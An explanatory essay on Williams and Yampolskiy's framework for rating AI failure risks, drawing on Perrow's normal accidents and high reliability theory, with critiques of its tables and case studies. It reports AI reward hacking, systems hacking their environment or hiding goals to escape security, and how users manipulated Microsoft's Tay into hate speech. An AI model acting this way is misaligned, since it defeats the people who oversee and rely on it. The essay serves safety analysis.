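# Williams and Yampolskiy's Framework for Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures

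## Which theories of accidents does the framework build on?

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) proposes a framework for rating the risks of an AI system before it fails and choosing safeguards to match. Many of its ideas come from the study of industrial accidents, which developed around nuclear plants, chemical works and aircraft carriers. Others come from AI safety, the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing unintended harm. The work began as a master's thesis of the same title, which Williams (2021) submitted at the University of Louisville in April 2021, with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy as committee chair. A preprint followed the same month, and the journal *Philosophies* published the article in June. OpenAI had released GPT-3, then the best-known large language model, the year before, but most of the failures in the article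 involve older kinds of AI, such as image classifiers, game-playing programs, security robots and autonomous vehicles.

Williams and Yampolskiy study the properties of a system near an accident instead of looking for a single root cause. This approach goes back to the American sociologist Charles Perrow, who arrived at it by studying the Three Mile Island accident, the worst in the history of American nuclear power.

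### Three Mile Island

The reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had two separate loops of water. Water in the primary loop carried heat away from the core, under enough pressure to keep the water from boiling. It passed the heat to the secondary loop in the steam generators, and steam from the secondary loop drove the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, which held both water and steam, regulated the pressure of the primary loop and had a relief valve on top.

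Shortly after four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed the secondary loop stopped, probably because a little water had leaked into the air lines of a purification unit. The turbine shut down automatically. The primary water was now losing less heat, so it warmed and expanded, and the relief valve opened, as it should have. Eight seconds in, control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction, but radioactive decay kept producing heat.

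Emergency pumps started, and an operator saw them running. But a valve was closed on each of the two emergency lines, perhaps since a test two days earlier, so no water reached the steam generators. Two lights on the panel showed that the valves were closed. A maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had fallen far enough that the relief valve should have closed, but it stuck open. The panel light for that valve showed only that the power holding it open had gone off, which the operators took to mean that the valve had closed.

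*Book Review*, a summary of Perrow's 1984 book *Normal Accidents* for an Ohio University course, lists the four failures he counts in the Three Mile Island accident: the loss of the cooling pumps, the closed valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading indicator. In *Accidents, Normal*, a 2001 encyclopedia entry, Perrow adds that three of the four had happened before and that the operators would have handled any one of them easily.

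The failures hid one another. With the valves closed, the steam generators boiled dry in under two minutes. The primary water then reheated and expanded, which raised the level in the pressurizer while the stuck valve was draining the loop. No instrument showed how much water was in the core. According to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the US nuclear regulator, the operators judged it by the level in the pressurizer, which was high.

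Two minutes into the accident, high-pressure pumps began pouring about 1,000 gallons a minute into the primary loop. The operators had learned never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because they would lose much of their control over the pressure and might damage the plant. So they shut off one pump and cut the other to a trickle. Soon the water in the core began to boil. The steam pushed more water up into the pressurizer, and the water-level reading looked even more reassuring.

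There were other clues that the relief valve was open, but each had an innocent explanation. The pipe below the valve was hot, and one emergency procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve. But a valve had been leaking for weeks, and the pipe was often close to that temperature anyway. More than a hundred alarms went off within minutes. The relief valve stayed open for two hours and 22 minutes, until someone shut a backup valve below it. According to Perrow, more than half of the core melted.

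Perrow calls an event like this a normal accident, or system accident, in which several failures interact in ways that the operators did not expect and could not understand at the time. "Normal" means that the possibility of such an accident is inherent in the system and would remain even with better staff. It does not mean that such accidents are frequent.

Perrow's claim that nobody could have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island is in tension with an earlier event he describes in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, an article from 1981. In September 1977, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the same kind of valve stuck open and the operators cut the injection of water in the same way. They avoided a similar accident partly because the plant was running at about nine percent of capacity. An engineer at the manufacturer wrote a memo asking for a warning to all similar plants, but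 it was still being passed around the company when Three Mile Island happened. Perrow answers that utilities were sending the regulator some 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and that only hindsight picks out the one that mattered. He also notes that the corrected instructions proved dangerous when operators followed them at another plant some months later. These points support his claim, but they don't change the fact that someone had recognized the danger and asked for a warning before the accident.

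### Complexity, coupling and control

In 1981, Perrow used "highly interactive" and "tightly coupled" to mean the same property. He separated them in his 1984 book, and his theory depends on that distinction.

Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts of a system affect each other in unplanned, hidden or non-linear ways. Perrow gives a list of symptoms more than a measure: parts that sit close together, one component serving several others, feedback loops, controls that interact, and operators who must infer the state of the process from indirect readings. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is interactively complex. Coupling describes how much slack and time a system allows. In a tightly coupled system, the process cannot wait, the steps come in one fixed order, only one method works, and the only buffers are those the designers built in.

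Perrow's chart places industries on two axes, one running from linear to complex interactions and the other from loose to tight coupling. Nuclear plants are complex and tightly coupled. Dams are also tightly coupled but linear, so when part of a dam fails, everyone can understand what is happening even if nobody can stop it. Universities are complex but loosely coupled, since a department can find a substitute for an absent teacher and a dean can delay or retract a bad decision. Most manufacturing is loosely coupled and linear, so a fault halfway along an assembly line will not combine unexpectedly with a fault near the end. An industry's position on the chart can change. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled once rules on separation and narrow routes kept aircraft further out of each other's way.

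Perrow's theory of normal accidents is narrower than its reputation suggests, because it applies only to systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. He denies that the Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and Exxon Valdez disasters were normal accidents, because people made large, avoidable mistakes in each. Williams and Yampolskiy write at one point that any system will produce normal accidents at a large enough scale. This leaves out both conditions, which are essential to the theory, but their next paragraph restores them.

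Perrow argued that the two properties create a dilemma about who should be in charge. Tight coupling requires centralized control, because events move fast and only the top of the organization sees the whole system. Complexity requires decentralized control, because only the people close to the equipment can make sense of small failures that combine in odd ways. A nuclear plant needs both, and Perrow thought it "difficult, and perhaps impossible" for one organization to provide both. He saw no clear solution except massive redesign, which would reduce efficiency. He was prepared to recommend scaling back or abandoning systems that could kill hundreds of people at once.

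Williams and Yampolskiy reverse cause and effect in Perrow's dilemma. In their version, decentralization reduces coupling and increases complexity, while centralization does the opposite. For Perrow, the technology comes first and determines what the organization must be able to do. The difference matters in practice. The steam generators at Three Mile Island could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 in some other designs, and changing the chain of command would not have lengthened that time.

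### High reliability organizations

Other researchers studied cases that Perrow's theory seemed to rule out. Karlene Roberts writes in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that she, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin began this work at Berkeley in the mid-1980s, and that the psychologist Karl Weick soon joined them. The group studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant. They used the term "high reliability organization" for one that runs hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents.

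Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld reviewed the case studies in 1999 and found five common traits. The first is preoccupation with failure, which means that staff treat small anomalies as symptoms of a problem in the system. The second is reluctance to simplify interpretations, and the third is sensitivity to operations, meaning constant attention to the front line. The fourth is commitment to resilience, which means practice at catching errors and recovering from them. The fifth is deference to expertise, which means that in a crisis whoever understands the problem makes the decision, whatever their rank. Williams and Yampolskiy use another of Weick's lists, which overlaps with this one and adds redundancy, training through simulation and only a limited role for trial and error.

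The reply to Perrow's dilemma is that a shared culture lets an organization centralize its goals and priorities while leaving decisions to people on the spot, who will decide much as its leaders would have. La Porte and Paula Consolini reported in 1991 that even the lowest-ranking seaman on an aircraft carrier can call off a landing.

Three Mile Island suggests that a common culture spreads good judgment only to the extent that the organization already understands its own technology. The operators there acted locally, quickly and in line with their shared training, but the training was wrong for the event, so they all made the same mistake.

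Evidence from past accidents has not settled the argument either. Perrow reports that the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories in 1993 against accidents and near misses in the handling of American nuclear weapons, and found high reliability theory inadequate. But none of these events led to an accidental nuclear detonation, which can also be read as evidence that the safeguards worked.

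### Drift over time

Williams and Yampolskiy adopt the version proposed by Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia, who argued in 2009 that the two camps were describing different periods in the life of the same organization.

As Williams and Yampolskiy summarize it, the argument starts from the Swiss cheese model, in which each layer of protection is a slice with moving holes. An accident happens when the holes line up, as they always will given enough time. Shrivastava and colleagues reply that "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes" if the wait may be longer than the system's working life. The important question is whether something makes the accident happen sooner. Disaster incubation theory suggests one way this could happen, in which a good safety record makes people complacent and they come to treat small deviations as normal.

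Scott Snook gave the best-known account of this process in his study of a friendly fire accident. In 1994, two American fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The weather was clear, and the helicopters were on an announced flight plan. Snook called the process practical drift, the slow departure of everyday practice from written procedure. Leemann (2011), in *Practical drift and writing safety rules*, lists the three dimensions of Snook's model as situational coupling, the logic by which people act, and time.

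Together, the theories describe how a reliable organization can become prone to accidents. It begins with tight procedures that its staff know well. Over the years, each unit develops its own quicker ways of working, and the parts of the system come to depend on each other less. While the organization is still highly reliable, it can contain the incidents that follow, and high reliability theory describes this period well. Then an emergency or an unusual mission suddenly requires all the parts to work closely together again, but they no longer fit. The system looks far more complex to its operators than it did on paper, and a normal accident becomes possible.

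Three Mile Island partly fits this pattern. One procedure required the operators to shut the backup valve when the drain pipe reached 130°F, but they had grown used to seeing temperatures near 200°F.

The account is persuasive about how safe organizations decay, and it implies that a rating of a system's design can become outdated even if the design doesn't change. One weakness is that Snook and Perrow use "coupling" differently. Snook means how closely people's actions are tied to procedure and to each other, while Perrow means how much time people have to respond to a failure. Ignoring procedure loosens coupling in Snook's sense but doesn't give a crew more time. The other weakness is that defenders of high reliability theory can respond to any accident by saying that the organization had stopped being a high reliability organization beforehand, and if they can always say this, no accident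 can count as evidence against the theory.

### The objection from engineering

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks both camps have poor foundations. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues complain in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) that Perrow illustrates complexity and coupling without properly defining them, and then gives each industry a single position on his chart. Engineers distinguish several kinds of each property, and two plants in one industry can differ a great deal. Perrow conceded in a footnote that he might have placed industries partly by a rough idea of how often they had system accidents, which would make the chart circular.

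They also compare the chart with the accident record. Commercial aircraft and nuclear weapons are in the dangerous quadrant but have had remarkably few accidents, while mining is outside it and has always killed many people.

Williams and Yampolskiy are more critical of high reliability theory. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers loosened the coupling by dividing the airspace into sectors and keeping aircraft well apart. A seaman on an aircraft carrier can only make a decision that moves the system toward a state that is nearly always safe. A pilot who breaks off a landing at a crowded airport may fly into the path of another aircraft, and needs knowledge of the whole system to avoid it. La Porte and Consolini themselves describe organizations whose staff have "nearly full knowledge" of the technology, which operators of an interactively complex system lack.

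Their deepest objection is that both schools confuse reliability with safety. Reliability is the probability that a component does what its specification requires, over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. A system can have either one without the other. NASA's Mars Polar Lander, for example, crashed in 1999 even though its legs, software and engines all worked as specified. When the legs unfolded during the descent, they produced spurious signals, which engineers knew about and expected. The software interpreted these as a touchdown, because its programmers had been told that such signals meant one, and switched off the engines. The designers had overlooked how the parts would interact, and a duplicate of any part would presumably have done the same thing.

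A defender of Perrow could reply that the lander did suffer a failure in his sense, because he lists design among the things that can fail, along with equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and environment. Perrow also wrote in 1981 that a normal accident can have a single source if it leads to events nobody anticipated. The comparison with mining also fails, because the theory predicts how often system accidents happen, not accidents of every kind, and Perrow says explicitly that the usual mine accident is a preventable component failure. He had himself cited air traffic control as a system that became more loosely coupled. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, grant that the safety of such loosely coupled systems seems to support him.

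These replies create problems of their own. If a flawed design counts as a failure, almost every accident involves a failure, and the word distinguishes very little. If only system accidents count, someone has to decide after each disaster whether the operators could have understood it, and people who know the outcome are bad at judging that. The complaint about definitions also still holds. Perrow cites a 1999 study by Wolf and Berniker that measured complexity and coupling in chemical plants and, by his account, supports the theory, but it covers only one industry. Anyone who applies the two properties to a new kind of technology has to decide again how to measure them. Williams and Yampolskiy define coupling in their own way, as the density and strength of the connections between parts.

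## How does the framework rate an AI system?

Williams and Yampolskiy turned these theories into a form that an assessor can fill in before an AI system goes into use. The assessor scores the system around the AI, then the AI itself, and then looks up the safeguards recommended for those scores.

The format has a predecessor in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019), which assigned short codes to past failures. The codes recorded each failure's consequences, how intentional it was, how easily it could have been prevented, and the stage of the product's life at which the fault arose. For example, an Amazon warehouse robot punctured a container of bear spray, and the paper coded this as physical harm to individuals, negligent, preventable with some difficulty, and a fault of testing. Williams and Yampolskiy wanted to rate systems before any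 failure, so they also had to include the equipment and people around the AI.

### Choosing what to rate

The assessor first decides where the AI ends and the rest of the system begins. Perrow had warned that people could argue endlessly over such boundaries. Williams and Yampolskiy accept that drawing them takes some intuition, and they suggest repeating parts of the analysis with different boundaries. The same flaw can be harmless or dangerous depending on the AI's surroundings. For example, a genetic algorithm, which improves candidate solutions by mutation and selection, sometimes exploits a bug in its simulator. This is amusing in a laboratory, but a similar bug in an autonomous vehicle could hurt someone.

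The next step is to list the targets, which are anything in the world that the AI's output can affect. An AI that controls part of a chemical plant has at least five: the software signal in its computer, the electrical output of the controller, the movement of a valve, the flow of fluid through the valve, and some variable in the reaction downstream. Williams and Yampolskiy recommend choosing targets at very different scales, because each has its own consequences and an assessor who considers only the valve may overlook the reaction. Targets can also be indirect, as when an AI system only advises the people who make a decision or only posts on social media.

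### Could anyone step in?

Four scores, the timely intervention indicators, describe whether people could step in before a malfunction did harm.

Time delay is how long the AI's output takes to have a significant effect on the target. Only the order of magnitude matters, such as seconds, minutes or hours. Observability runs from 0 for a complete black box to 5 for an AI whose relevant workings are trivial to understand. Human attention is the number of hours a day an operator spends monitoring the AI when nothing seems wrong, or the time between checks if nobody monitors it regularly. Correctability runs from 0 for a failure nobody can correct to 5 for one that is trivial to correct. It is high if operators can switch the AI off without disrupting the system, or if a backup can take over quickly.

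The indicators depend on one another. A delay of several hours does not help if nobody is watching the system or if the people watching cannot tell what it is doing. Williams and Yampolskiy also cite a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge to argue that automation weakens human control. Operators of a highly automated system pay less attention to it, understand it less well and lose the skills they would need to take over. If a self-driving system fails, the person who has to drive is out of practice. So a correctability score that was right when the system was new may be too high a few years later.

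Williams and Yampolskiy's setup for these scores has two flaws. First, they define time delay in relation to a particular target but don't tell the assessor to repeat the indicators for each target. In the chemical plant, the electrical signal changes almost at once while the reaction may take much longer to respond, so a single entry cannot show both delays. Second, their definition of observability includes how closely people watch the system and how easily they can correct a failure, both of which the assessor also scores separately.

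### Imagining an attacker

For each target, the assessor then estimates the maximum damage by imagining that a human adversary has taken over the AI component and is trying to do as much harm as possible. The estimate includes injuries and other harms as well as financial losses. Williams and Yampolskiy use this scenario because the true worst case would be unimaginably unlikely or would require a superhuman AI. The result serves as an upper limit on expected harm. Accidents should nearly always do much less, because few AI failures are deliberate. Of the 92 incidents in a public database of AI failures in 2021, Williams and Yampolskiy found some malicious intent in eight.

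Williams and Yampolskiy admit that the estimate of maximum damage is very rough, and illustrate this with an AI that controls cooling in a nuclear plant. One assessor might put the maximum damage at a lost day of production, because a backup would take over. Another might assume that the backup fails too, and count the loss of the core. A third might notice that the containment could also fail, and count harm to millions of people.

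The example also shows that the figure may not be an upper limit on the harm. The assessor is supposed to consider the AI component in isolation, but a normal accident involves several failures at once. An accident in which the backup and the containment also fail might do more harm than an attacker who controls only the AI.

### Coupling and complexity

The assessor now rates how strongly the AI is coupled to its surroundings and how complex the interactions are. Williams and Yampolskiy call interactions linear when a few observations are enough to predict what will happen, and complex when there are sudden jumps in behavior. A table combines the two scores into a system accident risk:

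| Coupling | Linear interactions | Moderate interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Medium | High | Catastrophic |
| Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Low | Low | Low | Medium |

The table is equivalent to scoring each property 0, 1 or 2 and adding the scores. A total of 0 or 1 means low risk, 2 means medium, 3 means high and 4 means catastrophic.

Adding the scores lets one property make up for the lack of the other, but Perrow's theory requires both. Perrow's dams (tight but linear) and universities (complex but loose) each score 2 in total, which the framework rates as a medium risk of a system accident. But Perrow writes that the usual accident in a linear system such as a dam is a preventable failure of a component, and universities have plenty of slack. Multiplying the scores would fit his theory better, since a system that scored 0 on either property would then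 score 0 overall.

A more serious problem is that it is unclear what the assessor should count as coupling. For Perrow, coupling depends on slack and time, but Williams and Yampolskiy base it on connections, and describe tightly coupled systems as having many paths between components and often feedback loops. Perrow counts feedback loops and interconnected subsystems as signs of complexity. SINTEF's *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, a review of accident theories from a Norwegian research institute, explains that feedback loops add complexity because they can amplify, suppress or even reverse a change, which makes it hard for operators to diagnose a fault or predict what their own actions will do.

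With the broader definition, a system full of feedback loops scores high on both coupling and complexity, so the table counts the same fact twice. A simple chain of steps that runs too fast for anyone to interrupt could score low on both. Time still appears in the framework as one of the timely intervention indicators, but it isn't a separate part of the system accident risk. Williams and Yampolskiy also apply their definition inconsistently when they follow Perrow in calling dams tightly coupled, since a dam has few of the dense connections they describe.

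The glossary in Williams's master's thesis defines tight coupling in a way closer to Perrow's, as one component relying on another, especially when the effect follows very quickly. The journal article has no glossary.

The scoring instructions are also incomplete. Williams and Yampolskiy first say that coupling should have only three categories, because finer distinctions would probably be arbitrary. They then ask for scores from 1 to 5 for both coupling and complexity, without explaining how five scores become three categories. A system that scores 4 on both scales would have a catastrophic risk if 4 and 5 count as the top category, but a medium risk if only 5 does and 2 to 4 count as the middle.

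Even a careful rating may become wrong as circumstances change. SINTEF describes a gas blowout in November 2004 at Snorre A, a Norwegian oil platform. The people who planned the well work did not consider it particularly complex. Once gas was escaping, the crew needed drilling mud to regain control, but a supply ship bringing it might have ignited the gas. Pumping the mud also required the main power supply, which was off because of the same danger. Nobody had anticipated that combination. If an assessor had rated the platform beforehand as highly coupled with moderate interactions, its risk in the framework's table would have been high. During the blowout the interactions were complex, so the rating would have been catastrophic. Williams and Yampolskiy acknowledge that interactions can also become less complex, since a process that looks complex to a new operator can become linear with experience.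 They conclude that the difference between complex and linear is ultimately subjective.

### Energy and the knowledge gap

The potential damage rating depends on two other properties. One is energy level, the amount of energy available to or produced by the system that contains the AI. Battery-operated devices, household appliances and computers rate low. Transport systems, small factories and mines rate medium, and nuclear power, space travel and some chemical plants rate high. The choice of energy follows a long tradition in safety research. According to SINTEF, in the 1960s researchers began classifying injuries by the form of energy involved, and they came to see an accident as harmful energy reaching someone through inadequate barriers.

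The knowledge gap is the difference between how well people understand a technology and how widely they use it. The gap is large when a company puts an immature technology into production, and small when trained people operate a mature one.

The letter in the rating stands for low, medium, high or catastrophic damage. The number shows how remote the victims are: 1 for operators, 2 for other staff and users, 3 for bystanders and 4 for future generations.

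| Energy level | Low knowledge gap | Medium knowledge gap | High knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | H3 | H3 | C4 |
| Medium | M3 | M3 | H4 |
| Low | L2 | L2 | M4 |

The table's columns for low and medium knowledge gaps are identical, so distinguishing between the two doesn't change the result. A large knowledge gap always gives a 4, whatever the energy level. The number 1 never appears in the table, although an accompanying diagram limits the harm from the least dangerous systems to operators.

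Most software can receive only two ratings, because computers count as low-energy. A program that runs on ordinary computers scores L2 (the victims are users) if the technology is well understood and M4 (the victims are future generations) if it is poorly understood. It can never score a 3, the number for bystanders.

Rating potential damage by energy can work badly for automated stock trading. Scott and Yampolskiy include the "flash crash" of May 2010 among their AI failures. Trading algorithms contributed to a fall of about nine percent in the Dow Jones index during the crash, which lasted 36 minutes. Trading programs use little energy, and the damage came from the decisions they made. The framework's estimate of maximum damage would include the money at risk, but a target with a maximum damage of billions of dollars could still have a potential damage rating of "low".

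### Scoring the AI itself

The ratings so far concern the AI's surroundings, while four AI safety levels, each rated from 0 to 3, describe the AI in any setting. Williams and Yampolskiy adapted the autonomy scale from a 2007 paper by Amy Hudson and Larry Reeker. In the table, a reinforcement learner is a program that learns by trial and error from rewards, and AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Reward hacking means getting the reward without doing the task.

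| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Escape potential | Anthropomorphization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Little or none (if-statement, simple feedback controller) | No goals (conventional software) | None (conventional software) | None (calculator, home computer) |
| 1 | Limited, well-understood optimization (image classifier, GPT-2) | Basic goal seeking (numerical optimization) | Meets the goal in unexpected, unwanted ways (genetic algorithms) | Superficially human (ASIMO, robotic pets) |
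| 2 | Has goals and interacts repeatedly with an environment (reinforcement learners, agents trained by genetic algorithms) | Seeks subgoals, can hack its reward (genetic algorithm, reinforcement learner) | Intentionally tries to hack its environment (advanced reinforcement learners) | Software supports the illusion of humanity (Alexa, Sophia) |
| 3 | Acts independently on its own motivation (humans, AGI) | Seeks self-improvement, can hide its goals (humans, AGI) | Able and driven to break through most security (AGI) | Passes for human in unrestricted communication (AGI) |

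Williams and Yampolskiy saw little risk of a hostile escape at levels 1 and 2. Programs had already got around the rules of a game. In 2018, one found a series of seemingly random actions that exploited a bug and greatly raised its score without making progress in the game. But Williams and Yampolskiy thought the unfamiliar conditions of the real world would be a barrier to escape for an AI trained in a simulator, so they advised more caution with realistic simulators.

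Anthropomorphization differs from the other three scales because it mostly measures how human the AI seems to people. Williams and Yampolskiy include it because a friendly, humanlike product encourages misconceptions about AI safety. They also think an AI would probably need general intelligence to pass for human without restrictions, but they warn against assuming such an AI would be safe.

An AI that successfully hides its goals will look as if it belongs below level 3 of goal complexity, so the score is least reliable for the AIs that are most important to rate correctly.

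### From scores to safeguards

The framework never combines its scores into a single number. Seven rules connect them to safeguards instead:

| Condition | Measure |
|---|---|
| The time delay is very small, and observability or attention is poor | Add an oversight component or a monitoring protocol, unless the system's effects are trivial |
| Correctability is low, and the system cannot go offline | Build and maintain a non-AI backup |
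| System accident risk is medium or higher | Look for ways to reduce complexity around the AI, and add centralized control in and around it |
| Significant damage to third and fourth parties is possible | Set up an ethics committee, which is "absolutely necessary for continued operation" |
| A target has high damage potential | Use conventional, non-AI safeguards and human oversight |
| Any AI safety level is 2 or higher | Take standard cybersecurity measures as if the AI were a weak human adversary, teach staff about AI hazards and create an ethics board |
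| Any AI safety level is 3 or may reach it | Air-gap the AI (disconnect it from outside networks), impose strict protocols for interacting with it, and consult an ethics board and AI safety experts |

Several of the rules are sensible engineering. Factories surround welding robots with layers of protection because of the harm the robots could do, even though their control systems are simple. Backups are useful for modest software too. An email filter will sometimes discard an important message, so a search should include the junk folder.

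The rule about centralized control is the hardest to defend. Williams and Yampolskiy believe that centralization lowers complexity but raises coupling, and in their table a step down in one cancels a step up in the other. For example, a system with medium coupling and complex interactions has a total of 3, which is a high risk. After one step of centralization, it has high coupling and moderate interactions, and the total is still 3. Williams and Yampolskiy also say the aim is to reach the lower left corner of the table, where both properties are low, but centralization moves a system toward the upper left. Centralization lowers the rating only if it reduces complexity by more than it raises coupling, and they give no reason to expect that.

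The one exception is a system that already has high coupling. Its coupling score cannot go any higher, so centralizing it appears to have no downside, and its rating can fall from catastrophic to high.

SINTEF summarizes Perrow's advice for a complex but loosely coupled system as decentralized control. The framework's table rates such a system as a medium risk, and the rule then calls for the opposite, more centralized control.

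The same rule applies to medium, high and catastrophic risks, which together fill six of the nine cells in the table, so a rating worse than medium doesn't lead to any stronger measure. Perrow was willing to abandon the most dangerous systems, but the framework has no rule for when an operator should do so.

Most of the other conditions depend on words such as "poor", "low" and "significant", for which Williams and Yampolskiy set no thresholds. The rules based on the AI safety levels have clear thresholds, but a single score can trigger them. A voice assistant at level 2 for anthropomorphization needs the same precautions as a program that tries to hack its environment. A reinforcement learner in a laboratory would need an ethics board too, although Williams and Yampolskiy say elsewhere that most research AI controls nothing important and needs no complex safety measures.

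Williams and Yampolskiy acknowledge that safety measures can make accidents more likely by increasing coupling and complexity. They also warn that a monitoring component that gives misleading information can be worse than one that only reports a malfunction. But the procedure has no step for rating the system again after the oversight component and the backup are added.

Williams and Yampolskiy defend the roughness of the scheme. They designed it to direct attention to the relevant properties of a system without "unwieldy amounts of accuracy", and they conclude that it strikes a balance between being so rigid that it is brittle and so subjective that it is useless. They have a point, because complexity is hard to measure, as SINTEF also notes, and a finer scale would only give a false impression of precision.

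This is a good defence of the list of targets, the imaginary attacker and the timely intervention indicators. An operator who discovers that a system acts within seconds and that nobody checks it for weeks has learned something useful, whatever the exact scores. The defence is weaker for the tables, because even with more accurate scores, a medium knowledge gap would not affect the rating, and an operator could not tell whether centralized control will make a system safer.

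## Do the paper's case studies support its ratings?

In the journal article, Williams and Yampolskiy try out their scheme on three systems: the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, Amazon's product recommendation algorithm, and Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day because it was posting hate speech. In the preprint, they use HAL 9000 instead of Amazon's algorithm. HAL is the computer that runs a spaceship and kills members of its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Although HAL is fictional, it is a useful test of the ratings because it is the only one of the four systems that people depend on to stay alive.

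| System | Time delay | Observability (0–5) | Human attention | Correctability (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roomba | Seconds | 3 | Intermittent, weeks | 5 |
| Amazon | Seconds | 3 | Daily | 2 |
| Tay | Seconds | 1 | Minutes | 2 |
| HAL 9000 | Milliseconds | 1 | Intermittent, weeks | 0 |

| Target | Maximum damage | System accident risk | Potential damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roomba: movement | $200 | Medium | L2 |
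| Roomba: cleanliness of the floor | $0 | Low | L2 |
| Amazon: products shown | $5 billion and 10 lives | Low | L2 |
| Amazon: consumer spending | $10 billion | Medium | L2 |
| Tay: tweets | Loss of reputation | Catastrophic | L2 |
| HAL: life support | $10 billion and 4 lives | High | L2 |
| HAL: navigation | $10 billion and 4 lives | Low | M3 |
| HAL: relations with the crew | $5 billion | High | M4 |

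### Tay, from inputs to safeguards

Tay imitated a young American woman and learned speech patterns from the people who talked to it. Williams and Yampolskiy rated it five years after it failed, so they knew what had gone wrong.

Williams and Yampolskiy first rate Tay on the timely intervention indicators. Tay's tweets went out within seconds. They rate observability 0 or 1 because the engineers had apparently failed to notice the problem, though they admit this is hard to judge without inside information. Staff were probably watching all the time but could not read every tweet. They rate correctability 2.

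Tay's only target is the creation of tweets. An attacker could damage Microsoft's reputation by making Tay produce hate speech, but Williams and Yampolskiy do not estimate what that would cost. They rate coupling and complexity as high because people on a social network affect each other strongly and in complicated ways, so the system accident risk is catastrophic. The knowledge gap is medium because companies had deployed chatbots on this scale only a few times. Combined with low energy, that gives a rating of L2.

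On the AI safety levels, the paper rates Tay 2 for autonomy because it talked freely with users and learned from them. Tay also gets a 2 for anthropomorphization because many people treated it as a person and "indoctrination" worked on it. Its goal complexity is 1, and its escape potential is 0 because it could only produce text.

Four of the framework's seven rules then apply:

- The short delay and poor observability call for oversight. Williams and Yampolskiy recommend that a person check each tweet before it goes out.
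- The system accident risk calls for less complexity and more central control. They recommend a person in the loop again, because a socially skilled human finds conversations easier to predict.
- The high damage potential calls for conventional safeguards and human oversight. Tay already had scripted replies for controversial topics, so they put the failure down to too little oversight.
- The autonomy score calls for an ethics board, which they think might have foreseen the "PR nightmare". The same rule requires cybersecurity measures and staff training, but they don't mention either.

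The backup rule does not apply, because Microsoft could simply take Tay offline.

### Would checking every tweet have worked?

Three of the four rules lead to the same measure, having people check Tay's tweets, so the advice for Tay depends largely on whether they could have done so. Hernandez (2016) reported in *Microsoft Silences Its Tay AI Chatbot After Racist Rants* that Tay's account had more than 96,000 tweets by 24 March, the day after its launch. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, Microsoft suspended Tay after 16 hours. That is about 100 tweets a minute. If checking each tweet took ten seconds, Microsoft would have needed about 17 people working without a break.

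Microsoft is large enough to have paid people to approve Tay's tweets on the first day, so Williams and Yampolskiy have a point when they call the measure affordable. But the number of checkers would have to grow with Tay's popularity, and a person who approves thousands of harmless tweets may miss a bad one.

Microsoft's account suggests a narrower problem. According to PCWorld, Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". Lee did not explain how the attack worked, but many people believed that users had exploited the phrase "repeat after me", which made Tay repeat whatever followed and perhaps learn it for later use.

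If they were right, Microsoft could have removed the feature or stopped Tay from learning through it. Either change would have followed the framework's rule by reducing the complexity around the AI. The rule was better than Williams and Yampolskiy's application of it, which skipped such changes and proposed a human checker. At the time, an AI expert quoted in Fortune (2016) proposed a blacklist of terms or a narrower range of replies, and also suggested moderating Tay by hand for the first few days, even if that slowed it down.

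Some evidence also suggests that the engineers did notice. A Washington Post article in the AI Incident Database describes signs that Tay's staff stepped in during the day. After users tried hard to make Tay support Gamergate, a campaign tied to a controversy over sexism in video games, it began sending almost identical replies on the subject. The engineers could have seen the problem by reading Tay's public tweets, even though its inner workings may well have been opaque.

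The failure also doesn't support the catastrophic rating for system accidents, because Microsoft described a single oversight that users deliberately exploited, not several failures that interacted.

Tay's failure a week later looks more like a system accident. On 30 March Microsoft put Tay back on Twitter by mistake during a test. *Microsoft's Tay 'AI' Bot Returns, Disastrously* (Meyer, 2016) describes how it got stuck in a loop, talking to itself and a few other accounts. It tweeted several times a second that someone was too fast and should rest, flooding the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Williams and Yampolskiy associate this kind of feedback loop with tight coupling, and it happened without an attacker. It would have been better evidence for their rating than the hate speech, but they write only that Microsoft took Tay offline permanently after an incident.

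### Slips of editing

Several inconsistencies are probably careless editing. The conclusion of the journal article still mentions a fictional example, although HAL is gone. The table gives Amazon's influence on consumer spending a medium system accident risk, which is correct for low coupling and complex interactions, but Williams and Yampolskiy call the risk high when they recommend safeguards. They also call Tay's risk high after rating it catastrophic. For Amazon's choice of products, they write that an attacker could cause dozens or hundreds of deaths, but enter ten lives in the table.

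None of these slips changes the paper's advice, because its rule on system accidents is the same for every rating from medium upward, and ten deaths are enough to count as high damage.

The observability scores are a more serious problem. Williams and Yampolskiy call the Roomba "only poorly observable" and Amazon's deep learning a black box with low observability, but give both systems 3 out of 5. An assessor with only the scores could not tell whether the rule about poor observability applies.

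### The same rating for a dirty floor and $10 billion

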